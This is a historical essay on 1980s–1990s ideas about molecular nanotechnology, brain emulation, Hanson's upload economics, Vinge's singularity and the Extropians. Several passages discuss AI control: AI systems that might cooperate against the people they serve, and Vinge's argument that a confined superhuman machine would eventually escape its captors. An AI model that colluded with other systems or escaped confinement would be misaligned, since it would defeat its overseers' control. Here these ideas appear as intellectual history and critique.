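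Drexler designed a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb for scientists and engineers who would still need programmable assemblers. The user plugs it into a computer and moves a simulated arm on the screen while a real arm inside moves real molecules. The working space is a sphere no wider than a human hair, with room for millions of assemblers. Sensors surround it, then an explosive charge of metal and oxidiser, then a thick shell of diamond composite and more sensors. If anyone breaks in, the charge heats the contents past the melting point of every known substance, and the diamond shell contains the blast. The whole device would have about a million times the volume of the working space, leaving room for very thick protection.

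The main flaw in the plan is that information could leave the sealed laboratory. Drexler wanted hobbyists, students and engineers to build even "voracious replicators" inside, partly so that society would learn how to stop them. But someone who perfected a dangerous replicator there could keep the design, and would then need only one unrestricted assembler to build it. Drexler admitted that other groups would eventually develop such assemblers. His argument for design-ahead applies equally to attackers, who could design and test weapons in advance and be ready to build them the day they got an assembler.

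To postpone the independent development of assemblers by others, Drexler suggested that the leading force destroy its records of how it had made the first ones. The protein machines used in the early steps would be obsolete by then, so the leaders would no longer need the designs. He called this a delaying tactic and thought only totalitarian policing could stop independent development for good.

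### Machines that check other machines

Drexler proposed redundancy for AI because software sealed in a diamond shell would be of little use. Several computers running the same program protect against a broken chip, but they all repeat any mistake in the program. In design diversity, separate teams write different programs for the same job, and the programs run side by side and vote on the answer. If each of three programs gives a wrong answer once in a thousand times, and their mistakes are independent, two or more will be wrong at once about three times in a million.

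Mistakes in separately designed systems are often not independent. In 1986, the year Drexler's book came out, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers worked separately from the same specification. On a million test cases, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent, because different programmers tended to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Design diversity still helps, but a designer can't calculate the chance that all the programs fail together by multiplying their individual chances of failure.

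Drexler also described governments as a sort of artificial intelligence, "gross, sluggish, and befuddled, yet superhuman in their sheer capability", which people restrain by setting institutions against each other. He thought AI systems could check and balance one another in the same way. This plan is reasonable for machines that make unrelated errors, but less convincing for machines with goals, which might do better by cooperating with each other against the people they serve. The branches of a government also depend on people outside it, such as voters and soldiers, and Drexler had just argued that AI could make such people unnecessary.

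Drexler's long-term answer to replicators was the active shield, an automatic defence that would attack dangerous replicators wherever they appeared, somewhat like white blood cells. Engineers would develop it by staging an arms race inside sealed laboratories. Teams of people and automated design systems would invent threats and defences and set them against each other, much as EURISKO had done with its simulated fleets. Engineers would then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space.

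Drexler gave three reasons for thinking that shields could win:

- Living things have defended themselves against viruses and bacteria for a billion years, so molecular machines can stop molecular replicators.
- Defenders are on home ground and can prepare positions and supplies in advance.
- AI that designs a million times faster than human engineers could put a million years of engineering into the shields in a single year.

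The example from biology shows that defence is possible, but not that it is reliable enough. Immune systems often fail, as Drexler acknowledged, and a species survives because some of its members do. A defence against a replicator that could consume the biosphere could not fail even once. The million-year lead also depends on the programs and fast experiments in his argument for automated engineering, so the defence against assemblers would require AI that was already very capable and under control.

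Shields also pose a political problem. Drexler hoped they could protect people without threatening them, and he gave an example from the 1980s debate over missile defence in space. A system that fires only at a mass launch of missiles, whichever side launches them, can't help either side attack. But a shield against new kinds of replicators would need new instructions as threats changed, and anyone able to send those instructions would control a weapon present everywhere.

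### Why Drexler rejected bans

In chapter 12 Drexler considered several ways to stop the development of these dangerous technologies and rejected each. He argued that a scientist who quits leaves the work to others. A law against the research binds only the countries that pass it, so a very successful campaign in the democracies would hand the lead to a more repressive state. A conqueror could impose a ban by force, but that would mean occupying countries with nuclear weapons and then trusting the conqueror to give up the research too.

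A worldwide treaty was the most promising of these options, but he gave two reasons why it would fail. The first was that nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, so a treaty can define what it forbids, whereas biochemistry leads gradually to molecular nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, with no natural stopping point. The second was that inspectors can look for reactors and missiles, but not for microscopic replicators or software in someone's basement. The history of biological weapons supports his point about inspection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them but ran a huge secret programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

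Drexler instead wanted the democracies to stay far enough ahead that they would not panic and cut corners, and to use the time to build shields. He thought open institutions would reassure other countries, and he hoped the Soviet Union might take part.

The best objection is that a race for such a lead could itself start a war, and Drexler's own chapters contain much of the evidence for this. He wrote that with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He doubted that a secret programme could stay secret and thought an opponent that feared a decisive weapon might attack while it still could. He also expected the leading force to use its temporary military superiority to keep others from catching up, which is what such an opponent would fear. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, another chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, describes a scenario in which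 Japan, Europe and the United States race one another while military planners grow more alarmed with every war game they play. In a later paper published by the Foresight Institute, Mark Gubrud argued that such a race would probably end in large-scale war before anyone reached a new technological plateau. He preferred arms control with inspection, though he thought it would take unprecedented restraint.

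Drexler pointed out that to verify a ban, each side's experts would have to be constantly inside the other's laboratories, a relationship as close as full cooperation. Governments that managed this could use it to slow down together as easily as to build together, so the need for inspection doesn't favor either choice. Much then depends on how close a rival is to building an assembler. Stopping would give a hostile state the lead if it were a month away, but if nobody were within decades, the main loss from a pause would be the benefits of the research. Nobody was close in 1986, and the Soviet Union, the rival Drexler had in mind, broke up in 1991.

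He did accept "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until defences were ready. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed a similar idea under the name differential technological development.

### Fact forums and hypertext

Whoever was in the lead would have to judge difficult technical claims correctly. Drexler thought existing institutions did this badly because officials hid mistakes, experts argued through the newspapers, and most voters couldn't check what the experts said. He proposed fact forums, based on the "science court" idea of the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz. Opposing experts would state their claims, question each other under set rules and answer to a neutral panel. The panel would publish what the two sides agreed on and where they still differed, and leave policy to the public.

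A forum like this could be useful for a question such as whether a chemical causes cancer. It would have had more trouble with assemblers, because the evidence was mostly calculations about machines nobody could test, and the experts disagreed about which field's standards should apply.

Drexler expected more from hypertext, the linked electronic text that Theodor Nelson had been promoting since the 1960s. In Nelson's Xanadu system, anyone could publish, readers would pay small royalties automatically, and every link would work in both directions, so a reader could see everything critics had attached to a claim. Drexler estimated that following a reference would take about one second, compared with several hundred in a library. He also thought good arguments would become easy to recognise, since a claim that went years without a serious objection would have passed a real test.

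Drexler was right about the speed and roughly right about the date, since he expected prices low enough for a mass market within ten years. The World Wide Web, which opened to the public in 1991, did most of what he described but lacked the royalties and two-way links. It has not cleared away nonsense "almost as soon as it pops into sight". The missing links may be part of the reason, but people also have to want to read the criticism, and Drexler mostly assumed they would.

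### The Foresight Institute

In 1986, the year the book appeared, Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded the Foresight Institute to carry out this programme. The institute was a small educational charity in Palo Alto, California. Its purpose came from a passage in the book where Drexler wrote that people would have a better chance if "a sound set of ideas has been hammered out" before the breakthroughs caught the public's attention.

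Like Drexler, many in the early circle came from the campaign for space settlements. Kantrowitz, who joined the institute's advisers in 1988, had chaired the L5 Society for years. The other advisers listed in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) were Minsky, the physicist Gerald Feinberg and Stewart Brand, creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

Readers of the institute's newsletter, *Foresight Update*, took distant prospects seriously. The October 1988 issue proposed a BioArchive, a frozen store of tissue from endangered species that future molecular machines could use to restore those species. Collectors would not need to identify or separate the species, so they could drag a rake through the rainforest canopy from a helicopter and freeze the scraps of leaf. The same issue reported that about fifty students had attended Drexler's ten-week course at Stanford, and that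 there was now an online discussion group, sci.nanotech.

Groups also formed elsewhere. In *Report on Nanocon 1*, Cramer (1989) described in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* a three-day meeting in Seattle that February, which a local study group had helped organise. Some outsiders were critical. In *Nanotechnology Critique*, Garfinkel (1990) traced what he called a "cult of Nanotechnology" to the Nanotechnology Study Group and compared *Engines of Creation* to its manifesto.

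Members of the circle also tried to build the hypertext system. In 1988 the design software company Autodesk bought 80 percent of Xanadu, a decision that Drexler's book helped to bring about, according to the Foresight Institute. The programmer Mark Miller rejoined Xanadu the same year. In *The Open Society and Its Media*, Miller (1994) wrote that he did so largely out of fear of nanotechnology. He had concluded that no individual was clever enough to solve its dangers, and at the time he thought better public discussion was the only hope. Xanadu promised a first product within 18 months, but it had nothing on sale when Autodesk gave up on it in 1992. In *The Curse of Xanadu*, Wolf (1995) called Xanadu the longest-running vaporware project in the history of computing.

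Miller and Drexler also wrote three papers in 1988 on software that works like a market. In these "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, programs buy and sell computer time, memory and each other's services. Secure boundaries stop one program from taking what belongs to another, as property law does among people, and prices direct resources to the programs that use them best. Miller and Drexler expected such a market to become more intelligent as programs and people traded in it, which fits Drexler's suggestion in the book that markets are already a loose kind of artificial intelligence. The market also offers a way to get useful work from programs that nobody fully trusts. This interest in security continued in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, where Peterson, Miller and Duettmann discussed the dangers of insecure computers, nanotechnology and AI together.

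### The 1989 conference and the place of AI

The institute's first research conference took place on 27–29 October 1989. An earthquake ten days earlier forced the organisers to move most of it from Stanford University to a hotel in Palo Alto. The Foresight Institute's *1989*, a retrospective on the meeting, reports 150 invited participants from three continents, including researchers from IBM, AT&T Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo. Drexler opened by warning that the United States "must join in or risk being left behind". He now saw the rival as Japan, whose government had made molecular engineering a national priority.

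Most of the talks were about work that laboratories could already do. John Foster of IBM showed how to image single atoms and pin molecules to a surface. Tracy Handel of DuPont, where DeGrado's group had designed the alpha-4 protein, spoke about protein design. Others covered molecular modelling, self-assembling materials, molecular electronics, quantum transistors and very small conventional machines. Drexler presented an assembler design that would position molecules to within 0.04 nanometres, about a quarter the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Few of the laboratory researchers were trying to build an assembler. The meeting let Drexler present his proposal to people with the relevant skills, but their attendance did not mean they thought it would work.

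The organisers gave most of Sunday afternoon to consequences, which was unusual for a technical conference. The Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* lists a political scientist on an environmentalist's hopes and fears, the economist Gordon Tullock on economic effects, and a panel on mistakes to avoid in public policy. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, discussed how to control self-replicating systems, a subject the institute later turned into its Foresight Guidelines. Kantrowitz argued for open research over secret research, which was hard to reconcile with Drexler's idea of destroying the records. Openness suited the institute much better because the institute depended on persuading people.

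AI had a small part in the first conference. Nils Nilsson, the AI researcher who chaired Stanford's computer science department, welcomed the guests, but none of the 17 talks had AI in its title. The closest was by Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who would call in 2000 for giving up some of this research. The organisers had first planned a short talk from him on computing and AI, but in the final programme it became "What could we do with a trillion processors?", and Joy admitted he had trouble imagining an answer. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* recalls that members had argued among themselves since that conference about whether nanotechnology or AI would come first.

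The newsletters also gave AI little space. Of about fifteen items in the October 1988 issue's main list of contents, only one, on human memory, bears directly on AI, though the editors promised an article called "AI Directions" for the next issue. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 10* (1990) opens with an article by Drexler on molecular research. Shafer (1990), in *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions*, reported Feinberg's plea for an early public debate and his worry that for some technologies it "may already be getting to be too late". But the institute made AI one of its main subjects only much later. One likely reason is that Drexler could calculate how a molecular bearing would behave, but had said that nobody could project how to program a machine that thinks.

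In his article on memory, Merkle avoided that problem by asking only how much hardware such a machine would need. Earlier writers had estimated the brain's memory by counting synapses, which gave at least 10^13 bits. Merkle preferred the work of Thomas Landauer at Bell Communications Research, who had analysed experiments on how much people remember of what they read, see and hear. In every kind of test, people stored about two bits a second, which comes to a few hundred megabytes over a lifetime. Landauer had not measured physical skills such as riding a bicycle, and the size of a memory does not indicate how fast a machine must think. Merkle still concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than engineers already had, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware".

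## Nanocomputers and copied brains as a route to AI, 1988 to 1998

Drexler's fallback of copying the brain offered a way to get the organisation that Merkle said was missing. Over the next decade, Merkle and several other writers developed this idea into an argument that molecular nanotechnology would produce AI even if nobody ever learned to program it. They expected molecular machines to make computing so cheap that hardware would no longer be a limit, and to let researchers scan a brain in enough detail to copy it.

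### A computer made of sliding rods

Drexler did the most detailed work on cheap computing. Minsky supervised his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991). Drexler's textbook *Nanosystems* (1992) has a long chapter on mechanical computers, which gives dimensions, error rates and a cooling system for the sliding-rod design he had sketched in 1986.

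The basic switch is a pair of rods, each about a nanometre wide, that cross at right angles inside a solid housing. Each rod has small knobs, and its position represents a 0 or a 1. In one position, a knob on the first rod blocks a knob on the second, so the second rod cannot slide when the computer's clock mechanism pulls on it. Moving the first rod to its other position lets the second slide freely.

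Several input rods can cross one output rod. If each input rod blocks the output rod when its value is 0, the output rod moves only when every input is 1. If the moved position represents 0, this is a NAND gate, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, summarises the book's standard design. It has a million of these gates and 10,000 data registers in a cube 400 nanometres on a side. It performs about a billion operations a second, roughly ten times as many as a 1998 desktop computer, and uses about 60 nanowatts.

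Most of that power goes into erasing data. Moving the rods wastes little energy because springs return most of it. At 0.013 × 10^-21 joules per gate per cycle, a million gates working a billion times a second give off 13 nanowatts. Resetting a register erases one bit, which by the laws of thermodynamics releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If all 10,000 registers reset on every cycle, they give off at least 30 nanowatts. According to another part of *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Merkle suggested that circuits that avoid erasing data could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, though the clock would have to run more slowly.

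Heat also limits how densely these computers can be packed together. A cubic centimetre packed solid with them would give off about a megawatt. The book's list of feasible devices, reprinted in a 1999 Slashdot review, includes a cooling system that removes 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre. At 10^16 instructions per second per watt, 100 kilowatts is enough for 10^21 instructions per second, which matches the largest computer on the list.

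Freitas expected electronic devices of similar size to switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the rods, because electrons are much lighter than atoms. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10\*\*-24 joules*, described a proposed superconducting switch that, if kept at 4 degrees above absolute zero, would use a thousandth of the energy he then attributed to a rod-logic gate.

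Nobody has built a rod-logic computer. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Merkle, Freitas and colleagues replaced the sliding rods with a simpler mechanism, but they had no working system either. In 2015 Drexler still thought that a billion-cycle-a-second computer with a few megabytes of storage could fit in a cubic micron, a thousandth the volume of a human cell. But according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he did not expect nanofactories capable of making one to exist within ten years. The calculations of how well the computer would work assume parts that no existing tool can assemble.

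### How many operations a brain performs

To estimate what such a computer could do for AI, the writers needed to know how much computing a brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on robot vision. Programmers knew how many calculations a computer needs to find edges and movement in an image, which is similar to what the retina does. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, put the retina's work at about a billion calculations a second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had multiplied that figure by 10,000 to get 10^13 a second for the whole brain. The multiplier was a compromise between the ratio of the brain's cell count to the retina's and the much larger ratio of their volumes.

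Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, made his own version of the retina estimate and compared it with two others. It goes as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each carries the output of a cell that compares the brightness of a small spot with the brightness around it.
2. Merkle assumed that one comparison takes about 100 additions and happens about 100 times a second, which makes 10,000 additions a second per fibre.
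3. A million fibres at that rate make 10^10 additions a second for the retina.
4. The retina has about 10^8 nerve cells and the brain has 10^10 to 10^12, so the brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger.
5. Multiplying gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second.

Counting synapses gave a higher figure. With 10^15 synapses working about ten times a second, the brain performs 10^16 synapse operations a second.

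Merkle's third method started from the energy the brain uses. An impulse in an insulated nerve fibre jumps between gaps about a millimetre apart, and each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that acts as a small capacitor, which stores ½CV² of energy. With a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, one jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. If the brain uses 10 watts for these jumps, it can make at most 2 × 10^15 of them a second. Merkle then assumed one synapse per jump. People recognise an image in a tenth of a second, during which a signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres, or about 100 jumps, and can cross at most 100 synapses. He used that maximum as the actual number, so the conversion from jumps to synapses is the loosest part of the method.

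In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom took his low estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 operations per second, from Moravec's later work on the retina. For his high estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
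| Moravec, 1988 | Retina compared with robot vision, then scaled up | 10^13 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Retina, scaled up by number of cells | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy of nerve impulses | at most 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapses times firing rate | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Retina for the low figure, synapses for the high | 10^14 to 10^17 |

The methods disagree largely because they count different things. The retina estimates count the arithmetic a programmer would need to get the same result, while the synapse estimates count every signal, whether or not it affects the result. An addition in a computer is not equivalent to a signal at a synapse, and *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a later discussion of Merkle's figures, calls such comparisons apples to oranges. The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, since it does a fixed job and learns little.

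These disagreements hardly mattered to the argument about nanocomputers. A cubic centimetre of rod logic running at 10^21 instructions a second would match 10,000 brains on the highest estimate in the table and a billion on the lowest. Merkle went further and wrote that a desktop machine with 10^25 gate operations a second would equal a billion to a trillion people. But he counted one gate operation as equal to one brain operation. Even a simple addition takes many gate operations, and if each brain operation takes a thousand, his range drops to a million to a billion people.

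### Copying a brain without understanding it

Thomas Donaldson, a cryonics advocate, objected that computing power means little without software and a suitable machine design. In a post to the sci.nanotech group, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (Merkle, 1989), Merkle agreed that both were necessary and proposed copying them from a brain. Researchers would first image the brain with molecular precision. They would then work out what each small part does, as they had largely done for the retina, build a working equivalent of each, and connect these as the parts are connected in the brain. The "grand pattern" might remain mysterious, but the computer would have human abilities.

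This is brain emulation, also called uploading. Moravec had described a more dramatic version in 1988, which *Pattern Identity* retells. A robot surgeon opens an anaesthetised patient's skull and scans the first few millimetres of the brain with instruments in its hand. A computer simulates that layer. When the simulation behaves like the tissue, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer.

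Merkle's procedure needs much more than a wiring diagram. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of the 302-neuron nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*. Thirty years later nobody could reproduce the worm's full behaviour from the map, because it does not record how strongly each connection acts or how the cells change with experience. A scan at molecular precision might contain that information, but researchers would still have to learn how to read it. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec judged that direct imitation of nervous systems was very slow, though new instruments might change that, and he expected faster progress from building robots.

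Merkle also thought that people would most likely solve AI by combining partial knowledge of brains with ordinary programming, and that scanning guaranteed only a minimum. He worried that such a machine would do what its builders designed it to do, and that those who set its tasks might not be "someone we like very much". He was unimpressed by the fear that it would turn on its masters.

Minsky took the idea to a much larger audience in October 1994 with *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* in Scientific American. The magazine's standfirst answered the title's question with yes. The essay starts with ageing and worn-out body parts, then predicts that people will eventually replace their whole brains "using nanotechnology" (Minsky, 1994). Minsky thought people could then create "mind children" that think a million times faster than humans, the same speed-up that Drexler had used for his block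 of sapphire. The essay treats nanotechnology mainly as a way to build such minds and leaves understanding them to future research.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and later became an economist, asked what would happen if brain scanning worked before anyone could write an intelligent program. His paper *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compared uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program.

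Hanson used *Nanosystems* to imagine an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall. A body about 260 times shorter than a person's can swing its limbs about 260 times faster, so the upload would move and think at that speed. He assumed that a brain needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of memory. At 260 times normal speed, it would need 2.6 × 10^17 instructions a second, for which rod logic would use about 16 watts. By the book's figures, the memory and processors would take up about 0.06 cubic millimetres and fit inside a skull shrunk to that scale, which holds about 0.08. But 16 watts is a lot of heat for a body the size of an ant, so Hanson expected these uploads to glow in air or to live underwater to keep cool.

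His main argument was about wages and doesn't depend on uploads having tiny bodies. Suppose human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an upload lawyer can pay for her computer and find life worth living on $10,000. She can borrow the money to make a copy, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. Copying continues until contract lawyers earn little more than $10,000. A few willing uploads are enough, since copies need no childhood or training, and one person's copies could end up doing most of the legal work. Uploads could then borrow to learn other trades and lower wages there too.

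Competition would also change what uploads want. Those who were willing to work hard for little money and who valued even a hard life would make the most copies, and lenders would look for such people from the start. Hanson thought natural selection, which had become too slow to matter much in human affairs, would become powerful again.

Total wealth would still grow, so people who owned shares or land could stop working and get richer. Hanson therefore opposed bans and, if politicians had to act, preferred a tax on uploads to compensate those who lost out. People who lived on wages and owned little would depend entirely on that tax. Hanson admitted that governments often fail to make such bargains, and that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

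Hanson argued that delaying uploads would make matters worse. Computers would keep improving, so the first uploads would be faster and cheaper to copy from the start, and a few of them could be copied to fill most jobs before anyone else caught up. But he thought a delay in assemblers would make the change smaller, because ordinary manufacturing would have had time to improve, unless engineers had used the delay for design-ahead.

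All of this depended on AI being harder than scanning brains. In a later talk, *The Age of Em*, Hanson reported that experienced AI researchers typically thought their field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, which implied another two to four centuries.

### The computers that produced AI

The AI of the 2020s came from neural networks trained on conventional silicon chips, without molecular computers or scanned brains. This makes it possible to test the assumption that a lack of computing power held AI back.

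Hardware as powerful as a brain was not enough by itself. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^15 operations a second in 2008 and 10^16, the top of Merkle's range, in 2011, but nobody knew how to make them think. *Brain Efficiency: Much More Than You Wanted to Know*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and the discussion below it argue that about 1,000 graphics processors of a later generation could already run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, but researchers did not know the right algorithms.

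But computing power did much to help researchers find those algorithms. They knew the basic method for training networks in the 1980s, but it began to beat the alternatives on a wide range of problems only when they could train much larger networks on much more data. Cheaper computing also let them try more ideas. So Merkle and Moravec were right that hardware mattered a great deal, even though matching the brain's speed did not produce a mind.

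The early estimates also left out the computing needed for learning, because they counted only the operations needed to run an adult brain. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, Hanson's figure for a brain, would need about ten years for that, and developers have since trained models with more than a thousand times as much computing. The writers who planned to copy a brain could ignore this computing because a scanned brain would already contain what it had learned.

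Merkle's idea that engineers could build a mind without understanding its overall organisation has held up well, though the method turned out to be different. Engineers design the small parts of a network and its learning rule, and training produces an organisation that nobody designed and that researchers only partly understand.

Hanson's economics also applies to trained networks, because his argument about wages requires only a worker that is expensive to train and cheap to copy. Competition can then push the price of the work towards the cost of running another copy. His predictions about values apply less well, since they assume that the copies start with human desires and decide whether to copy themselves.

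The claim that molecular nanotechnology would lead to AI remains untested, because nobody has the technology. If rod logic worked as Drexler calculated, it would still be thousands of times more efficient than the chips of the 2020s, so it could make AI much cheaper to run. But AI was developed without molecular nanotechnology, and a forecast that intelligent machines would come only after assemblers would have placed them far too late.

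## Vinge, the Extropians and the dispute over how sudden the change would be, 1993 to 2008

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, expected machines to surpass human intelligence whether or not anyone built an assembler. He introduced the idea in a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* and set it out at length ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the singularity because it would be "a point where our old models must be discarded".

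Vinge also thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Economists and some of his own admirers doubted that, and they were still arguing about it fifteen years later. Molecular nanotechnology mattered to the argument because a factory that copies itself is the clearest example of a technology that might let one group get far ahead of everyone else.

### Four routes to greater intelligence

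Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
- A large computer network and its users "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- People become so closely connected to computers that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. But all of them except biology depend on better computer hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, most of the routes would close at once.

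Vinge thought that closely linking people and computers, which he called intelligence amplification, would probably be easier than creating pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He said least about biology. One of his suggestions combined it with computing by giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural circuits, which might produce animals with new senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

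Good had argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would design a better one. Vinge added a reason to expect each successor sooner than the last. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, in which a change is tested by whether the creatures that have it survive. People can imagine the results of an idea and reject it without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and it could use that speed to create its own successor. This explains why a smarter mind would solve a given problem sooner, but the next problem could be harder, which became Hanson's main objection.

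Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years, but a few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed. In that case, the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak. Engineers would then fail to automate chip design, so hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s. Vinge thought people might remember such a period as a golden age, although progress would end with it.

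### Vinge's doubts about confining a superhuman machine

Vinge credited Drexler with "spectacular insights" into how far technology could go, and he repeated Drexler's warning that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Vinge and Drexler disagreed about the safety of superhuman machines. By Vinge's account, Drexler thought people could confine the machines and still examine and use their results.

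Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data connection to captors who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the captors would be almost two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find a way out.

The comparison assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, and extra thinking time alone does not provide information about the outside world. Captors who accepted only the design of a bearing, and checked it with their own tools, would give the prisoner little opportunity to escape, but they would also gain little. More complicated designs would be harder to check, and a rival who accepted them would gain an advantage. Vinge similarly argued that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to work, would make it less capable, so competition would favour versions without them.

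Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". Drexler's block of sapphire, which does an engineer's work a million times faster, fits that description. Vinge was more interested in minds that are better as well as faster, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce one human insight. He thought most speculation dealt only with fast minds and so made the future look more familiar than it would be.

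### The Extropians

Vinge's readers included the Extropians, a largely Californian movement that grew up around the magazine *Extropy*. The British-born philosopher Max More founded the magazine in 1988, and according to Reboil's *Extropy*, it had run to 17 issues by 1996. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined extropy as a measure of "intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth", and Extropians as people who wanted more of it.

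The magazine mixed its subjects from the start. In the second issue, More wrote a column of nanotechnology news and reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children*. Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* lists the contents of a 1993 issue, which include Moravec on minds in cyberspace, the programmer Hal Finney on electronic cash, More on transforming oneself through technology, and J. Storrs Hall on nanocomputers. When the magazine moved to the web, *EXTROPY ONLINE now open for reading* (More, 1998) listed AI, uploading, molecular nanotechnology, biotechnology, life extension and cryonics among its topics, all under the heading of overcoming human limits.

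The Extropians' ideas fitted together. Someone who wanted to live indefinitely could hope for biotechnology to slow ageing, and could arrange to be frozen if it came too late. Drexler's cell repair machines might then revive the frozen body, or a scanner might copy the brain into a computer. Free markets were supposed to pay for the research and stop governments from forbidding it. The Observer (1995) also reported the influence of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek and comic books, as well as a special handshake and members who had chosen new names. Max More, for example, was born Max O'Connor.

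Many of the same people belonged to the Foresight Institute's circle. The 1993 issue of *Extropy* included an interview with Mark Miller, Drexler's co-author on software markets. Merkle wrote two articles for the magazine, and Hall, who moderated the sci.nanotech discussion group, wrote six. Keith Henson, who had helped to found the L5 Society, contributed to the second issue. Hanson, Szabo and Finney also took part in the Extropians' mailing list, where much of the serious argument took place.

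The Extropians had a reason to want all these technologies, but wanting them is not evidence that they would arrive together. In 1998 Vinge wrote that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He also warned that many successful ideologies have declared the same event both good and inevitable, though he allowed that such claims are sometimes true.

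### Hanson's economic objections

In 1998 Hanson tried to get Vinge's idea properly examined. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Good, Drexler, Minsky, Moravec, Miller and Gayle Pergamit, a co-author of *Unbounding the Future*, were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September.

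Hanson's own comment examined the claim that smarter minds would produce still smarter minds faster. He thought many people pictured an engineer who redesigns herself to be 1 percent smarter, over and over. Suppose the first step takes a week. The outcome depends on how quickly the steps get harder:

1. If every step is equally hard, each takes about 1 percent less time than the one before. The times then add up to only 101 weeks, however many steps there are, so her intelligence becomes infinite in about two years.
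2. If each step is 1 percent harder than the last, every step takes a week. She doubles her intelligence about every 70 weeks, which is fast but steady.
3. If each step is 2 percent harder, she slows down. By the time she is twice as smart, a step takes two weeks.

Hanson thought improvements usually get harder because people make the easy ones first. Students, for example, learn the most valuable ideas early. Average scores on intelligence tests rose through the twentieth century without accelerating, and computers made chip designers far more productive without making chips improve faster. He also distinguished a one-time jump in output from a rise in the growth rate. A tool that halves calculation time makes some products cheaper, but the economy need not grow faster afterwards.

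In those examples, people still did most of the work, so they do not show what would happen if machines did all of it. In the discussion, Finney made the related point that computers might have been too weak to affect overall progress. Hanson answered that even if computing came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current pace, the economy would double about every two years. That would be extremely fast by historical standards but might still be slower than Vinge had in mind.

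In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) described a familiar slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits how much they invest, and a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits investment. He thought past trends suggested a change to the fast mode in roughly a century and a half, perhaps sooner if the right technology appeared.

Despite his enthusiasm, More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, and would have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He made an exception for the case where "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" came first, since physical changes would then take much less time. Like Drexler, he tied the speed of progress to the speed of experiments, but he emphasised how slow experiments would hold a superintelligence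 back.

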